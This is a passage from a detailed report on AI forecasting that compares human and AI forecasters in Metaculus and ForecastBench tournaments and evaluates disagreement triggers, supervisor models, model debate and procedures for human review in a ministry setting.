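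Kotte measured each second model by how much closer it brought the selective curve to the curve for a perfect ranking. The table shows the share of the best available improvement that each way of choosing the second model missed. It covers three datasets and a fourth that Kotte selected after settling on the method.

| Choice of second model | Improvement missed, three datasets | Improvement missed, fourth dataset |
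|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the first model, trained separately | 54% | 41% |
| Random | 30% | 24% |
| Most accurate overall | 30% | 26% |
| Disagrees most with the first model | 29% | 30% |
| Most often right where the first model is wrong | 18% | 11% |

Choosing by disagreement was no better than choosing at random, because a model can disagree by making new mistakes. On the first three datasets, it trailed the best rule in the table by no more than the margin of error. How much a second model helps also depends on which model it assists. On one dataset, a Gemma model improved the ranking of XLM-R, an older model, by 32%, while XLM-R improved Gemma's by 8%.

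This is the clearest case in which adding a second model improved on the first model's confidence alone. Second models improved the ranking by about 22% on average, but the improvement halved when they supplied only their answers, without probabilities. A trigger that records only whether two models agree would therefore lose much of the benefit.

A ministry needs to change the winning rule before using it for forecasts. Suppose the first forecaster correctly gives 100 events an 80% chance, and 20 of them don't happen. On those 20, its Brier score is 0.64, while a second forecaster that answers 50% to everything scores better, at 0.25. The second looks like an excellent partner under the rule, although its forecasts carry no information and its score over all 100 events is worse, at 0.25 against 0.16. The rule works for tagging because a tagging error is a real mistake, whereas many bad forecasting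 scores are bad luck. A safer approach is to measure how much each candidate partner improves the review queue over all resolved questions. Kotte also tried a version of this, which missed 18% and 13% of the available improvement, about the same as the winning rule.

### Confidence as the rival signal

A model's confidence takes almost no effort to collect, but the term can refer to two signals. It can mean the probability the model gives its answer, which for a yes-or-no forecast amounts to the forecast's distance from 50%. It can also mean a separate score the model states when asked how sure it is.

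Schröder and colleagues collected stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, for forecasts of World Cup matches. The mean Brier score was 0.620 for the least confident group of forecasts and 0.423 for the most confident. This score is summed over three outcomes, so giving each outcome a one-third chance would score 0.667, only slightly worse than the least confident forecasts.

Stated confidence therefore sorted these forecasts well, but it may have added no information beyond the probabilities. A perfectly calibrated forecast of 40%, 30% and 30% has an expected score of 0.66, and one of 75%, 15% and 10% has an expected score of about 0.41. If the models were simply more confident about uneven matches, most of the gap between the groups would have appeared even if the forecasts could not have been improved. Disagreement had the same problem in Ramdowar's test.

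Stated confidence can also fail completely. In Lail's dice test, the model predicted the results of 100 rolls from a description of a die. The model's average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, but 15 when the description was detailed and the predictions were almost exactly right. Reviewing its least confident predictions did no better than reviewing random ones. A ministry therefore shouldn't rely on stated confidence without checking it against resolved questions.

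Confidence based on calibrated probabilities can be a much better flag. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* tests a model trained to read reports of medical trials. The model got about 89 of 1,218 questions wrong. Among the 80% of answers it was most confident in, only 2.6% were wrong. The remaining fifth contained about 64 errors, a rate of roughly 26%, so reviewing that fifth would have exposed more than two-thirds of the mistakes without a second model.

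Finding the errors was much easier than correcting them. Passing the least confident 10% of answers to a larger model slightly helped one version of the small model. In that pre-registered test, accuracy rose from 0.9269 to 0.9335, a net gain of about eight correct answers, although the 122 or so answers passed on probably included more than 30 mistakes. A specialist who could read the original trial reports might have corrected more of those mistakes, but the test involved no human reviewers.

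## What tournaments show about human forecasters' remaining advantage

Finding bad forecasts is useful only if people can improve them. The best evidence on this comes from tournaments in which people and AI forecasters answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. People had a large lead in mid-2025 and almost none a year later. These leads are averages over all questions, so people could still do better on the ones where AI forecasters disagree.

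### How Metaculus compares people with bots

Metaculus runs a recurring contest called FutureEval for AI forecasters, which it calls bots. A team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answers a random sample of the same questions. They are chosen for their record on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the spring 2026 season, when 173 bots competed on 297 questions on topics such as petrol prices and company listings. The Pros answered 99 of those questions.

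Their opponents are the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot can't join the team through luck on the shared questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's head-to-head score on a question is

100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened / Pros' probability of what happened)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Suppose the bots give a 30% chance that the governments will sign a ceasefire, and the Pros give it 15%. The bots score −19 if the governments do not sign and +69 if they do.

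The Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of that period, and neither team saw the other's numbers. A ministry's analyst with one morning and no colleagues to consult would probably do worse than the Pros. But the analyst can read the AI forecasters' reasoning, which the Pros could not. The contest doesn't measure how much that helps.

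### A lead that nearly disappeared

The table combines the seasons up to spring 2026 with the latest result, from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
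| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) |

A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, for example 49% instead of 60%. A score of −1.25 means the bots' probability was typically about 1% lower.

Neither 2026 result proves that the teams are equal. The spring interval is consistent with anything from a human lead of almost 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2. The wide summer interval in the table follows from Wilson's p-value of 0.935 for the difference between the teams, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The change from spring to summer is far too small to count as progress.

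The bots' scores fell in early 2025 after the contests, which had only yes-or-no questions in 2024, added numerical and multiple-choice questions that the bots struggled with. Metaculus also suspects that the Pros improved with practice as a team, so the lower scores don't mean that the bots were getting worse. Metaculus's own bot running GPT-4o fell from 4th of 55 in the first season to 82nd of 96 in the fourth, probably because its rivals had improved. In spring 2026 the bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and +3.47 on numerical ones, so the remaining human lead may be on yes-or-no questions, the kind the ministry asks. This evidence is weak because there were only 63 yes-or-no questions.

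The number of Pros who beat every bot has also fallen, from all ten in Q2 2025 to nine in spring 2026 and four that summer. This comparison favours the Pros, since each could learn from nine colleagues while each bot worked alone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament open to people and bots. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people.

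### Winning most questions without being more accurate

In spring the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which brought the average difference close to zero. The log score can produce this pattern even when neither side knows more. In the ceasefire example, the Pros win whenever the governments fail to sign. If governments sign in 22% of such cases, the Pros win 78% of the questions by 19 points each and lose the rest by 69 points each. Their average advantage is almost zero because their 15% forecast is about as much too low as the bots' 30% is too high.

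The 64% may therefore show only that the Pros gave forecasts closer to 0 or 1. They may also have known more on most questions and made a few serious mistakes. The published scores fit both explanations. Either way, the ministry should judge its analysts by their average score on reviewed questions, not by how often they beat the aggregate.

Individual questions could help separate the two explanations, but Metaculus does not name the ones that the Pros lost heavily. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) describes the best-documented human win, which came in a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it had an interest in the example. Before the Federal Reserve cut rates at its September 2025 meeting, Good Judgment's superforecasters kept their estimate of the chance of a cut at 100%. The market's estimate was in the low 90s,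 and the AI system's dipped below 90% before moving closer to the others.

The superforecasters were right, but the gain was small. Raising a forecast from 90% to 100% improves the Brier score by 0.01 if the event happens. The ministry values that improvement at €100, which is less than the €150 cost of a review. If the Fed had not cut rates, the change would have worsened the score by 0.19. Such a change improves the score on average only if the events happen more than 95% of the time, and one success isn't enough to show that they do.

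Human and AI forecasters can also be wrong together. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026, top human forecasters and AI forecasters both saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI solved one within months. One such surprise is weak evidence, because 5% events do happen, but Alexander describes a pattern in which both groups underestimate AI progress every year. On questions like these, the disagreement trigger and random checks of agreed forecasts could both miss the error.

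### Why a bigger panel can be a worse one

In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, while a team of the ten best scored −0.26. Wilson found that teams of 30 or more did worse than the team of ten. In spring, the best bot scored −4.51 alone, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten and levelled off at about 50 members. A team of four scored highest, but the differences among the small teams were within the noise, so an organisation could probably get most of the benefit of a team by combining two to four good bots.

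These scores measure accuracy, not spread, but weak members are likely to make a disagreement trigger less reliable too. Suppose five strong forecasters put a ceasefire at 18%, 20%, 20%, 22% and 25%. Their standard deviation is 2 points, and nobody needs to review the question. Adding five weak forecasters at 10%, 35%, 40%, 50% and 60% raises the standard deviation to 15 points, the ministry's threshold. An analyst might then spend a morning reviewing a disagreement that exists only because some forecasters are weak. The median would rise only from 20% to 23.5%, so the weak forecasts affect the aggregate much less than they affect the spread.

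Another weakness of a panel of strong bots is that bots from different makers can depend largely on one model and share its errors. Metaculus surveyed the bots' makers after the spring season, and the ten best-placed respondents, excluding its own bots, all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for their final forecasts. Nine of them used GPT-5.4. Disagreements among such bots would then reflect differences in search, instructions and the other models they use. The highest-placed open-source bot, nostreambot, includes Grok specifically because its forecasts are less correlated with those of the other models. The bot's 11th-place finish does not show that including Grok helped, but the choice is consistent with Mantic's finding about Grok 4.

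### The dispute over parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench gives a similar result through a less direct comparison. Its questions either ask about regularly published figures such as share prices (dataset questions) or come from forecasting platforms (market questions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported in July that the accuracy of several AI systems could no longer be distinguished from that of superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if two forecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would often produce a gap that large. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is weaker support for parity. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters'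 median.

Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters had last answered ForecastBench questions in July 2024, so the AI systems were being compared with two-year-old forecasts. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment also challenged the market questions because some, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend on standard data series and not on political judgement.

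Its other main objection was that AI systems may largely repeat the market prices available to them. The institute had itself reported a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices in its prompts. In the interest-rate test, the AI system only matched the market, and according to its explanation for one meeting, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

The Forecasting Research Institute had already acknowledged in its July post that the human forecasts were old. It warned that its comparison depended on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. When Alexander reviewed the field on 19 November, the July post was still the ForecastBench evidence cited for parity.

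*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested the objection about copying on 423,396 forecasts. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and some used them. One wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right". Dominus therefore compared everyone with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompts. On 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.083 against the market's 0.100, an improvement of 0.017. Cassi's system improved on the market by 0.022 on a different set of questions. A forecaster that only copied the price would show no improvement, so copying can't fully explain either result.

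Most AI forecasters did much worse. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was demonstrably more accurate than the price after a correction for testing so many entries at once. Dominus argues, however, that Cassi and the superforecasters don't need this correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. The results suggest that where a liquid market exists, its price gives a ministry a better check on an AI forecast than another average AI forecaster does.

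The Metaculus contests address some of Good Judgment's objections. The Pros are current, work as a team and discuss each question, yet their lead over the bots was close to zero in both 2026 seasons. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as finding that Pros were ahead "by a large margin". *AI forecasting in 2026* did report this in May, before the spring result came out in September. The contests do not settle the objection about copying, since bots may look up prices there too. In Q2 2025, 7 of the 19 bot makers who answered a survey said their bots checked for similar questions or prediction markets. The contests also do not test long-range forecasting, because their questions resolve within months.

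People may keep a clearer advantage on conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a ceasefire. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts Alexander consulted in November thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters, but they had no current measurements. If they are right, the type of question could be a better reason to call in an analyst than the spread of the forecasts.

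### Do people do better where bots disagree?

None of these results shows whether the human advantage is larger on disputed questions. It could be much larger there even though the Pros and the bots scored nearly the same on average. If the Pros had beaten the bots by 10 points on the 33 most disputed of the 99 spring questions, they would have trailed by about 3 points on the other 66, given the overall average. Sending only the disputed third to the Pros would then have improved the bots' average by 3.3 points and beaten either team alone. If the Pros had instead trailed the bots on the disputed questions, sending them those questions would have made the forecasts worse.

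The nearest published result comes from Dominus, who grouped forecasts by how far the market price was from 50%. The average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was closest to 50%. The difference in Brier score between the groups closest to and farthest from 50% was 0.035 over all entries, but only 0.013 among the 90 entries that matched or beat the market. Review may therefore have more to gain near 50%, which would favour the simple rule of reviewing the most uncertain aggregates. But nearly all of these forecasters were AI systems, and the analysis did not measure their disagreement with one another.

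Metaculus has the data for a direct test. For the Q2 2025 season, Metaculus published the bots' forecasts, the Pros' forecasts, the scores and its code, and it offers to share data with researchers. An analyst would take each yes-or-no question that both teams answered and calculate the standard deviation of the ten bots' probabilities when the question closed. The Pros' advantage is the head-to-head score with its sign reversed. A regression could then estimate

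Pros' advantage = b₀ + b₁ × spread + b₂ × distance of the bots' median from 50%

The coefficient b₁ measures how much more the Pros gain on disputed questions than on undisputed ones with the same median. A positive b₁ would support the trigger. If b₁ is near zero and b₂ is negative, the Pros gain more on uncertain questions whether or not the bots disagree, and the simple rule would be enough.

Several choices in the calculation could change the result. Some bots miss questions, and one member of the spring team answered only 71 of the 99, so the analyst should use a variance formula that corrects for small groups. The analyst should also repeat the regression after extremizing the bots' median, because review has to be more accurate than this corrected forecast. Replacing the Pros' forecast with an even mix of theirs and the bots' would test people's value as a correction. Numerical questions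 would need another measure of spread, such as Mantic's score-based one.

A single season has far too few questions for this test. The spring interval implies that the standard deviation of scores across questions was about 18 points. The table shows how precisely an analyst could compare the most and least disputed questions if scores in both groups varied that much.

| Questions in each group | 95% margin for one group's average | Difference between groups with an 80% chance of detection |
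|---|---|---|
| 33 | ±6.4 points | 12.5 points |
| 100 | ±3.6 points | 7.2 points |
| 200 | ±2.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 600 | ±1.5 points | 2.9 points |

With 33 questions per group, the analyst would have a good chance of noticing a difference only if the Pros' advantage were at least 12.5 points larger on disputed questions than on agreed ones. That is more than their lead over the bots in Q3 2024. A difference of 5 points could make review worthwhile, but the analyst would probably miss it with one season of data.

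Even these figures are optimistic. Only 63 of the spring questions had yes-or-no answers, which leaves 21 in each third. Scores probably vary more on disputed questions, where the two teams' forecasts are likely to be further apart. Separating the effect of spread from that of closeness to 50% also reduces precision because the two are correlated. If the correlation were 0.7, the smallest detectable difference with 33 questions per group would rise from 12.5 to about 17.5 points.

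Data from earlier seasons are less useful. In Q2 2025, the standard deviation of the scores was about 42 points, so a question from that season provides only about a fifth as much information as one from spring 2026. The bots were also much weaker then, and people may have been able to correct mistakes that current bots no longer make.

A contest designed for this purpose could choose the Pros' questions more usefully. The bots would forecast first. The organisers would then give the Pros 50 questions on which the bots disagreed widely and 50 on which they agreed, with similar medians in both groups, without telling them which were which. The organisers could detect a difference of about 10 points with one season of data, and about 5 points with four. Bot disagreement would also differ more between the two groups than in a random sample, because the organisers could choose from all of a season's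 roughly 300 questions. A ministry could run the same trial with its own analysts, but 100 reviews at €150 each would cost €15,000 per round.

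## What further research, model discussion or human review adds to a disputed forecast

Before sending a disputed forecast to an analyst, an organisation can run the forecasters again, have a model research the disagreement, or let the forecasters discuss it. All of these should cost much less than the illustrative €150 for a human review. The analyst then has to improve on the resulting forecast. Researchers have tested each of these responses, but nearly always on whole sets of questions rather than on the disputed ones alone.

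### More runs, and research into the disagreement

Averaging several runs of a forecaster removes some of the noise in a single run. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with a search tool lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. In *AIA Forecaster*, most of the benefit came from the first five runs, and going up to 15 added only a little.

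But an average gives a forecast based on a misread report the same weight as any other. Bridgewater's supervisor agent, a language model, is meant to find such mistakes. It reads the reasoning behind ten forecasts, identifies where they disagree, for example about how often similar events have happened, and runs searches to settle those points. It then gives a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction as high, medium or low. The system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the mean. In the ceasefire example, a supervisor could have looked up the report about the prisoner exchange and found that one forecaster had misread it.

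Bridgewater compared several ways of combining ten runs on 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A model picks the best of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor that cannot search | 0.1168 |
| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor that can search | 0.1125 |

The supervisor that could not search did worse than the plain mean. Bridgewater found that models in this role give too much weight to outlying forecasts. The supervisor that could search did better, but it could also use the mean when it was unsure, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from searching.

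The searching supervisor's gain over the mean, 0.0015, is probably within the noise. Bridgewater's significance tests do not cover this comparison, but by a rough calculation, the gain would be statistically significant only if the difference between the two methods' scores on each question had a standard deviation below about 0.017. Changing 30 of the forecasts from 40% to 30% would push it above that, however those questions resolved. The supervisor beat all ten runs on 3.8% of the questions, or about 19. The mean always lies between the highest and lowest runs and so can never beat them all, which means the supervisor must have changed at least those 19 forecasts and probably many more. A single randomly chosen run also scores 0.1182 in one of Bridgewater's comparisons and 0.1199 in another, a gap slightly larger than the supervisor's gain.

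It is also unclear whether the gain remains after extremizing. The complete system, which applies Platt scaling after the supervisor, scored 0.1076. Bridgewater reports the same score for Platt scaling in a comparison that uses the plain mean as its uncorrected baseline.

Even so, a small average gain could be worthwhile if it comes from a few questions. If the supervisor changed 50 of the 498 forecasts, it improved those 50 by an average of 0.015. That is the ministry's break-even point for a human review, and the supervisor would have reached it with only some searches.

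All ten runs used the same model, OpenAI's o3, so their disagreements came from chance and from differences in their searches. Further searching is well suited to resolving such disagreements. Five models from different companies may also interpret the same evidence differently, and a supervisor is also a language model with its own way of interpreting it.

Li and colleagues tested a version of Bridgewater's system on 250 prediction-market questions with a fixed set of documents, so the supervisor could not look anything up. It scored 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.197 for the average of five runs of the same model and 0.182 for a simple debate. All three did worse than a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved Yes, which would have scored 0.178. In their survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), Xu and colleagues conclude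 that extra computation helps when it diversifies or filters information, but not when it repeats unchanged inputs.

### Discussion among models

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether models forecast better after reading one another's reasoning. They used 202 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's Q2 2025 contest for bots. Three models first forecast each question independently. Each then reviewed all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and forecast again. The group's forecast was the median.

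Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others used three copies of one of these models. The researchers also varied whether all three members received the same background information or each received a different part of it. They measured log loss, the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Group | Background information | Before | After | p-value |
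|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

A drop of 0.020 means that the group typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 2% higher, for example 61.2% instead of 60%. The evidence for even this small gain is fairly weak. The researchers ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the usual correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. The similar gain when information was divided makes chance a less likely explanation. But the models were not pooling useful facts, because the background information, which came from summaries of Metaculus comments, had not significantly improved their forecasts. Forecasters that search for their own information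 might have more useful facts to share.

A second experiment also supports discussion among different models. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, asked small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to forecast 44 World Cup events, such as the winner of a knockout match, without a search tool. Groups of three then exchanged very short messages until they agreed on a forecast. The average of the groups' forecasts was more accurate than the average of the models' independent forecasts in 31 of the 44 events. In two other tasks, estimating the number of disks in a jar and rating research papers, groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion.

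The World Cup result may partly reflect extremizing. The market's favourites won 35 of the 44 events, so any process that made the models more confident in the favourites would usually have improved their scores. The researchers compared the groups with a plain average rather than an extremized one, which would have been easy to compute. Google's model also did better on its own than the groups did. But nobody could have known this beforehand, since the same model was the least accurate of the three at rating papers.

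*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) summarizes earlier research that gives reasons to expect little from debate among models. Choi and colleagues modelled such a debate as a martingale, a process in which the expected belief after the next round equals the current belief, so beliefs change but don't on average move toward the truth. They attribute most of the reported gains to majority voting. Models can also be poor at pooling what they know. On a benchmark that splits the necessary facts among several models, groups answered 30.1% of questions correctly, while a single model with all the facts answered 80.7%. If one AI forecaster has found a document that the others lack, the ministry should probably give the others the document rather than rely on discussion to share its contents.

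What the models exchange may also matter, because a model can copy another's probability without knowing the reasons for it. In Li and colleagues' test, three copies of one model debated using identical documents. When they exchanged only arguments with citations, without sharing their probabilities, the Brier score fell from 0.182 to 0.165. On a second set of 231 questions, the same change made almost no difference.

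Discussion also makes later disagreement less informative. In Li and colleagues' test, when the models had identical documents, one round of debate removed about three quarters of the spread, and the models' errors became almost perfectly correlated. The ministry should therefore measure the spread before any discussion and keep the original forecasts. If the forecasters agree afterwards, someone still has to check whether they changed their forecasts because of a new fact or merely moved toward one another.

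### When people and AI work together

The broadest evidence on human review comes from experiments on many kinds of tasks, most of them not forecasting. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

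*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people and AI together beat the better of the two by 0.46 when the people were more accurate, but fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses occurred in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction, so one might have hoped that newer systems would work better with people.

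*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, does not support that hope. It uses AI agents to find and analyse new experiments with generative AI, and its first release covers 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The benchmark is also a little too demanding, because the better partner in an experiment may have done better partly by luck. The results varied greatly between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

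This suggests that the ministry's average review may make forecasts less accurate. If the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as teams of professional forecasters, they are probably more accurate than most individual analysts, and combinations of people and AI have tended to lose accuracy when the AI is better. But an average over all cases is weak evidence about the few that a trigger selects, where the analyst might have an advantage. Combinations also did better in the 2026 data when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. A trigger divides the work by whole questions. It would be closer to those experiments if the analyst settled one disputed fact and left the probability to the AI forecasters.

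### Trials with geopolitical forecasts

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, developed and tested systems that combined human and machine forecasts of geopolitical events. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these systems, SAGE, and a competition in which 1,085 users forecast 398 real-world problems. SAGE showed people the output of statistical models as an anchor for their judgement. It also combined human and machine forecasts using a formula, with weights that depended partly on skill and a correction for overconfidence, so people influenced the final forecast but did not decide it.

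Berger and colleagues took two of their six datasets from this competition and from ForecastBench. They tested a rule in which a second person decides when the first person and the AI disagree. In all six datasets, this rule did worse than the AI alone, even though they chose a cut-off that suited the rule when turning the AI's probabilities into yes-or-no answers. Cross-validation gave much the same results.

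A short calculation explains why the AI is hard to beat. The rule departs from the AI's answer only when both people reject it. If each person is right with probability *h* and their errors are independent, two people who agree are right with probability

h² / (h² + (1 − h)²)

and the rule beats the AI only if this exceeds the AI's own accuracy. For people who are right 70% of the time, the limit is 84.5%. For people who are right 60% of the time, it is 69%. But if people tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is worth less and the limit falls. In the data from IARPA's competition, people agreed with one another far more than they agreed with the machine. A ministry that has a second analyst confirm every change to an AI forecast would get less protection than it might expect if both analysts trained in the same department and read the same cables.

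Medicine has used a version of this procedure for longer. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram independently. Berger and colleagues suggest that an AI could replace one of them, with a second radiologist needed only when the first disagreed with the AI. Their closest evidence comes from 100 magnified images of skin lesions, where the combined rule had its largest lead over a majority of three people, but the AI alone was more accurate than either. Disputes are also harder for a forecasting organisation to resolve than for a clinic, because a doctor can order a biopsy, while an analyst may have no further test available until the outcome is known.

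Averaging is a more promising way to combine AI and human forecasts. Bridgewater tested its system on 1,610 questions from a liquid prediction market. The system had a Brier score of 0.126, and the market price, which reflects the judgement of many traders, scored 0.111. A weighted average with about a third of the weight on the AI scored 0.106, better than either. On 76 easier questions, where the AI beat the market, adding the market price made the forecast slightly worse. Bridgewater set the weights using resolved questions, and the ministry could do the same to weight its analysts' forecasts.

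### How reviewers go wrong

Human review adds nothing when the reviewer accepts every AI answer, and it can do harm when the reviewer rejects a correct one. Berger and colleagues cite experiments in which people made both mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which people discounted the AI's correct answers.

For the pilot study *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had students and other adults forecast Polymarket questions in teams of three, with or without a language model. Ming then sorted the people who had used a model by how they had worked with it.

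| Forecasters | Number | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

People who used the model to check a guess scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. Ming attributes this to the model reinforcing their view when it should have challenged it. Those who mostly adopted the model's answer still had nearly twice its average error, so they cannot have copied its answers faithfully.

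The table can't show that one way of working causes better forecasts. Ming did not assign people to a style, two of the groups had only nine members, and teammates' forecasts were probably not independent. The nine who reasoned with the model also scored much higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and perspective-taking. They may already have been better forecasters, although Ming found that general cognitive ability did not predict accuracy among the people who had a model. The difference between these nine and the models alone was also not quite significant (p = 0.06). Still, the study gives reason to doubt that adding a person to the process is enough regardless of who they are or how they work.

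An analyst who finds a real mistake can still make the forecast worse by overcorrecting. Suppose the aggregate is 30% and the true probability is 20%. Lowering the forecast to 15% still improves the expected Brier score by 0.0075. Lowering it to 10% gains nothing, and lowering it to zero makes the score worse by 0.03. A change helps only if it is in the right direction and less than twice as large as the error. An analyst who has just discovered that one forecaster misread a report may well go too far, because the discovery is more vivid than the other four forecasts.

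Fatigue limits how many disputed forecasts one person can usefully review. Suppose an analyst's first review of the day improves the Brier score by 0.04, and each further review improves it by 0.005 less than the one before. If a review costs €150, the sixth only breaks even. The ninth has no effect, and the tenth makes the forecast worse. The day's average would not show this decline, so a ministry should record the order of the reviews as well as their results.

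### Changing the procedure

Some researchers have tried to keep people from trusting AI advice too much or too little by having them decide before they see it and then letting them revise. A forecasting organisation could do the same. The analyst would read the question and the documents without seeing the models' probabilities or reasoning, then record a forecast. The software would then show the five AI forecasts and where they disagree. The analyst would check those points of disagreement, enter a second forecast and name the evidence that justified any change.

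Asking the analyst for two forecasts takes longer than asking for comments on a finished one, but the ministry learns more. Once the questions resolve, it can compare the analyst's first forecast, the second forecast, the untouched aggregate, and a weighted average of the aggregate and the first forecast. If the weighted average does best, the analyst has useful information but too much control over the final number. If the second forecast is always close to the aggregate and no better than it, the analyst is probably deferring to the aggregate.

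Hiding the models' answers altogether is riskier. In a side experiment, Ming gave 30 people a model that asked questions and withheld answers. Of these, 30% reasoned with the model, compared with 21% in the main study. But the kind of people who would otherwise have adopted its answer scored 0.149, no better than people without AI. Nearly everyone disliked using the model.

The ministry could also adopt the supervisor's rule and keep the aggregate unless the analyst is highly confident that they have found a specific error, such as a misread report or an outdated figure. A general feeling that 30% is too high would not count. This should prevent many small, groundless changes, though Bridgewater tested the rule only on a language model. People's confidence may be less reliable than the model's, so the ministry would have to check on resolved questions whether its analysts' confident changes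 improved forecasts more than their hesitant ones.

Explanations from the AI may help or mislead. *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from working with AI when it explained its answers, but this finding came from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways too. An explanation that cites its sources gives the analyst something to check. If the analyst does not open the sources, several fluent explanations may only make the analyst more likely to defer to the AI.

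### Reasons for review other than accuracy

An organisation may want a person involved even if that person does not improve the forecast. Berger and colleagues point out that people prefer human agency in decisions with serious personal or ethical consequences, and that laws such as the European AI Act treat accountability as essential. If a ministry withdraws its staff from a city because of a forecast, an official has to be able to explain the decision to parliament and to the staff.

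A disagreement trigger is poorly suited to accountability. Berger and colleagues' rule ensures that at least one person has independently reached every final answer, whereas under the ministry's rule nobody looks at the forecasts on which the AI forecasters agree, including those behind its most serious decisions. If the aim is accountability, the ministry should select cases by what is at stake, however much the forecasts differ.

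A more accurate forecast can also lead to a worse result. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a case in which AI support made a business's forecasts more accurate and reduced product waste, but also lowered its overall sales. Even with a better forecast, someone has to decide how much waste to accept to avoid empty shelves, and that depends on the business's priorities.

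A judgement about the stakes should usually change the decision and not the probability. Suppose a ministry must decide whether to prepare an aid convoy in case two governments sign a ceasefire. If being unprepared would do ten times as much harm as preparing needlessly, the ministry should prepare whenever the chance of a ceasefire is above roughly 10%. If an analyst who thinks being unprepared would be a disaster raised the forecast from 15% to 40%, the ministry would have a worse forecast for every other use, and nobody could later tell whether the analyst had misjudged the chance or the stakes. It would be better to leave the forecast at 15% and argue openly for a low threshold.

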